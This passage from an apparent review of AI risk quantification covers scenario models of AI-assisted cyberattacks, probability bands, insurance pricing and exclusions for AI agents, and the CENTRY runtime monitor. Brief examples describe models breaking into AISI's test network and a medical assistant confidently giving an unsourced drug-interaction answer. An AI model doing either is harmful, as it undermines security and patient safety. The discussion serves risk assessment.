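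A Gaussian copula can also understate the chance that several stages fail together. With a correlation of 0.5, it gives a stage about a 13% chance of a 1-in-100 delay if another stage has one. For 1-in-10,000 delays, the chance is only about 2%. That drop may be unrealistic for stages that run on the same foundation model, because one faulty update could cause the worst delay in all of them. Perrier mentions the t-copula, which keeps extreme outcomes more closely linked, but doesn't use it in the simulation.

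### Splitting a harm into steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build their estimates from scenarios instead of a borrowed distribution. Their method, which they have mostly applied to cyberattacks, has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage from a successful one.
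3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators of an AI model's abilities, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how the numbers would change if attackers had a model with given scores.
6. Combine the estimates, and the uncertainty in each, by simulation.

Suppose criminals want to steal customer data from firms like the retailer. These numbers are invented:

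| | Little or no AI | With a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance of entering the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then reaching customer data | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then copying it unnoticed | 25% | 30% |
| Successful attacks per year | 2 | 7.2 |
| Damage per successful attack | $3 million | $3 million |
| Expected damage per year | $6 million | $21.6 million |

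No input rises by more than 60%, but the increases multiply, so the expected damage is 3.6 times as high. The breakdown also shows where a defense would help most. If better monitoring cut the chance of copying data unnoticed from 30% to 10%, expected damage would fall to $7.2 million.

Experts' judgements connect benchmark scores to the risk estimate. Suppose the experts think that a model that solves 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark would raise an attacker's chance of entering a network to 24%, and that one that solves 80% would raise it to 32%. An analyst can then interpolate to get 30% for a model that solves 70%, without assembling another panel. Analysts can therefore update the estimate quickly for each new model, but the link between scores and attacks is still the experts' opinion. The method also stops working once models solve nearly every task, because a capable model and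 a much more capable one then get similar scores.

### How uncertain the experts' answers are

Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a most likely value and a range. They use a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, compare them and revise them. The simulation draws a value for each input from the resulting distributions, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times.

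The width of the final range depends heavily on whether the errors in the inputs are independent. Suppose each of the six inputs in the example has a 90% range from half to double its best estimate. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for expected damage is about $4 million to $118 million. If all six inputs are too high or too low together, for instance because the experts misjudge how useful AI is to criminals, the range is about $340,000 to $1.4 billion.

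Few people know both AI and a field such as cybercrime well, so Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as simulated experts, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. Agreement with human experts is a reasonable minimum requirement, but both groups could be wrong. Simulated experts may also make similar errors. If ten of them run on one model and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent experts.

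Some inputs can come from records. Murray and colleagues describe how Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) used more than 12,000 real cyber incidents involving AI to choose typical attacks. Experts then identified the steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and the researchers measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps require. This bases the scenarios on real events, but it leaves out attacks that only a future model could make possible.

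Murray and colleagues describe their method as validated through extensive use on cyberattacks. That use shows that the method is practical, but not that its estimates are accurate. They acknowledge that data on harm from AI are too scarce for an easy empirical check, but they suggest a basic one. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses hardly change, analysts should review the model. This check would expose a large error in estimates of frequent harms, but a few years of low losses would reveal little about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

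They give two examples of claims their method could support, which are easy to confuse. The first is an exceedance probability, the probability that annual damage exceeds some amount. The second is 90% confidence that *expected* annual damage exceeds $1 billion, which describes uncertainty about an average. If the only risk were an attack costing $100 billion, with a known 2% chance of happening each year, expected annual damage would certainly be $2 billion, but 98% of years would have no damage.

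### Probability bands

Murray and colleagues contrast their approach with the probabilistic risk assessment for AI that Wisakanto and colleagues proposed in 2025. It starts with a model's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and traces how each could lead to harm. It estimates the likelihood of a scenario by multiplying three numbers:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

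If the three probabilities are 50%, 2% and 10%, their product is 0.1%. Wisakanto and colleagues place such a figure in a band of odds rather than treating it as precise, and the bands cover whole orders of magnitude. They also assign the harm a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and combine the band and the severity level in a risk matrix with ten levels.

Wide bands suit experts who can agree that a chance is nearer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 10 but can't be more exact, though they are harder to turn into a risk profile. If a likelihood band and a severity band each span a factor of ten, two scenarios in the same cell can differ a hundredfold in expected harm. Combining scenarios also widens the range in percentage points. If thirty independent scenarios each have a chance between 0.1% and 1%, the chance that at least one happens is between 3% and 26%.

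| | Scenario models (Murray and colleagues) | Probabilistic risk assessment (Wisakanto and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of scenarios | A representative set | A systematic search from the model's capabilities |
| Likelihood | A distribution for each step | A band of odds for the whole scenario |
| Severity | A distribution, in dollars for cyberattacks | A level, from marginal to globally catastrophic |
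| Result | A distribution of total harm | A level in a risk matrix |

Murray and colleagues think the systematic search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own shorter list, however, can leave scenarios out. If it covers only half of the real harm, the total will be half what it should be, however carefully the experts estimate each step. Early reactor analysts had the same problem when they missed accident sequences.

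### Pricing an agent from its test results

Insurers have to settle on a number, because they can't sell a policy without a price. Trout and colleagues propose this formula for the premium:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. The system term adjusts it for the agent's design and safeguards, and the sector term adjusts it for the industry. The accumulation term adds a charge for the risk that one fault causes losses for many customers at once.

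For the retailer's agent, the earlier figures give an expected loss of about $120,000 a year. Suppose the insurer multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 0.9 for retail and 1.25 for accumulation, which gives $108,000. If the insurer wants a profit margin of 10% of the premium, the premium is $108,000 / 0.9 = $120,000.

Trout and colleagues call the formula schematic, and it leaves out the insurer's expenses. If expenses were 30% of the premium, the premium would have to be $180,000.

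Insurers normally estimate the first two terms from past claims. Trout and colleagues want them to rely more on tests, partly because records of old losses go out of date quickly. Tests are also specific to a system, so they can show differences that industry averages hide between two agents that share a model but have different safeguards. Insurers can also run tests before they have any claims.

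One proposal for insuring AI agents uses separate tests for the frequency and severity of failures. Performance evaluations give the agent typical work and count its failures. Red teams try to make the agent fail, looking for the worst things it can do. Insurers would combine the red teams' findings with a kind of lookalike distribution, the costs of similar incidents that didn't involve AI, such as data breaches.

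The case is strongest for frequency. OpenAI replayed old conversations to predict rates of misbehavior, and its predictions were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. An insurer could cover an error of that size with a higher margin. For severity, Trout and colleagues write that red teaming "bounds the upper end", which overstates what it can show. A red team that can't make the agent pay out more than $50,000 has shown only that its own attacks failed. Two models released in 2026 broke into AISI's Zero Energy network, although AISI had thought that none released that year would.

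The formula could also count safeguards twice. If the insurer tests the agent with its fraud check switched on, the measured failure rate already includes the benefit of that check. A further discount for having a fraud check would then make the premium too low.

Trout and colleagues point to other kinds of insurance as evidence that technical assessment works. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Among 20 large cyber insurers, the gap in loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to better selection and loss control. But ranking insurers by results produces a gap between top and bottom even when they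 differ only in luck. Comparing insurers by the checks they required before the surge would be a better test.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Many existing insurance policies cover harm from AI agents without mentioning it. Trout and colleagues call this silent coverage and find it mainly in cyber, professional and general liability policies. Insurers have not charged for this risk separately, so the premiums provide no estimate of it.

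Insurers are starting to exclude AI from their policies. Since January 2026, they have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for American insurers. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and American regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. The standard definition covers any machine-learning system that can create content, so the exclusion applies equally to a chatbot that drafts emails and an agent that pays refunds.

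A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI, either as an addition to an existing policy or as a separate policy. The separate policies cover losses from causes such as false output, leaked data and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe this cover as expensive, often narrow and in short supply. The largest users of AI would need limits 10 to 100 times higher.

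The retailer could therefore insure part of a moderately large loss but not the $100 million loss its board asked about. Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses that begin with a fault in the underlying foundation model, because such a fault could affect many customers at once. This exclusion could leave the retailer without cover when every agent on its model fails. It may also lead to disputes over whether a wrong refund came from the model or from the way the retailer set it up.

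The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's report describes the risk of many losses from one cause as "currently low or manageable through exclusions", though it expects this to change quickly. That description gives some support to critics who consider the company's warnings overblown. The absence of a large shared loss so far is weak evidence for either side because the market is so young. Exclusions make a crisis among insurers less likely, but they leave the losses with the firms that use AI and the people it harms.

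As more insurers sell separate cover, their prices could provide a rough estimate of risk, as premiums for nuclear plants once did. Those prices will have the same gap for the largest losses, because the price of cover that stops at $50 million gives no estimate of the chance of larger losses.

### Updating the estimate after release

An insurer might revise its price once a year. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a model that would revise its estimate after every interaction between an AI system and its users. It treats risk as a hidden state with three parts, for the system's data, hardware and model, and repeats four steps:

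1. Predict what the system will do next.
2. Measure how surprising its actual behavior is, as −ln(p), where p is the probability that CENTRY had given to that behavior.
3. Infer which of the three parts best explains the behavior, and choose a response.
4. Update the model and the rules for responding.

Before release, the estimate starts from judgments about the three parts, such as how reliable the data sources are. It can also draw on records of earlier systems, because CENTRY can learn from a database of past cases that links unusual behavior to its causes.

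Banerjee and Raju illustrate the process with invented numbers for an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. CENTRY assigns a probability of 96% to a cautious answer. The assistant instead replies confidently, with no source, that a combination of two drugs needs no special review. The surprise is −ln(0.04) = 3.22, above the alarm level of 2.5.

CENTRY then represents the hidden risk from the data as a normal curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. It rates the data at 97.7%, the chance that this hidden value is above zero. It rates the hardware at 1.1% and the model at 3.6%. Because the data rating is above 90%, CENTRY switches off an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer.

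The predicted rating then falls to 2%, but this improvement comes from an assumed equation, not a measurement. In that equation, the new mean is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.4. If the last term were −0.15, the new mean would be zero and the rating would be 50%. Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested CENTRY on real systems.

CENTRY could provide evidence much faster than a method that waits for losses. The retailer's agent might have eight harmful incidents in a year but two million conversations, any of which could reveal a change in its behavior. The alerts could also become a record of near misses, which Banerjee and Raju suggest would help in countries where few incidents reach public databases. But they point out that surprising behavior isn't always harmful, and that harm can occur without it. For example, the agent may give a refund for a forged receipt that looks genuine, without triggering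 an alert.

The paper includes 28 theorems about CENTRY's behavior, each with its own assumptions. One limits the chance that any of the three parts exceeds its allowed risk over a period, if CENTRY's probabilities are accurate to within a known margin. To keep that chance below 5% over 30 days, with the 5% divided equally among the parts and days, each part can have only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of exceeding its limit on any day. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 5,400 days without a violation. Nobody can observe these violations directly either, because each part's risk is hidden.

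The ratings also have no fixed relationship to money or injuries. A data rating of 97.7% is not a 97.7% chance of harm, and CENTRY's formula for it does not include the amount of damage. To compare a rating with a limit on real harm, an analyst would need outcomes from many cases with similar ratings.

Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, so agents A and B from the first section would both pass a limit of $120,000 a year, although only agent B could lose more than $100 million. If harm has a tail index of 1 or less and no upper limit, its expected value is infinite and no budget is large enough. A limit on the chance of losing more than $100 million would avoid both problems, but CENTRY would need to estimate the tail, and ordinary conversations contain very little information about it.
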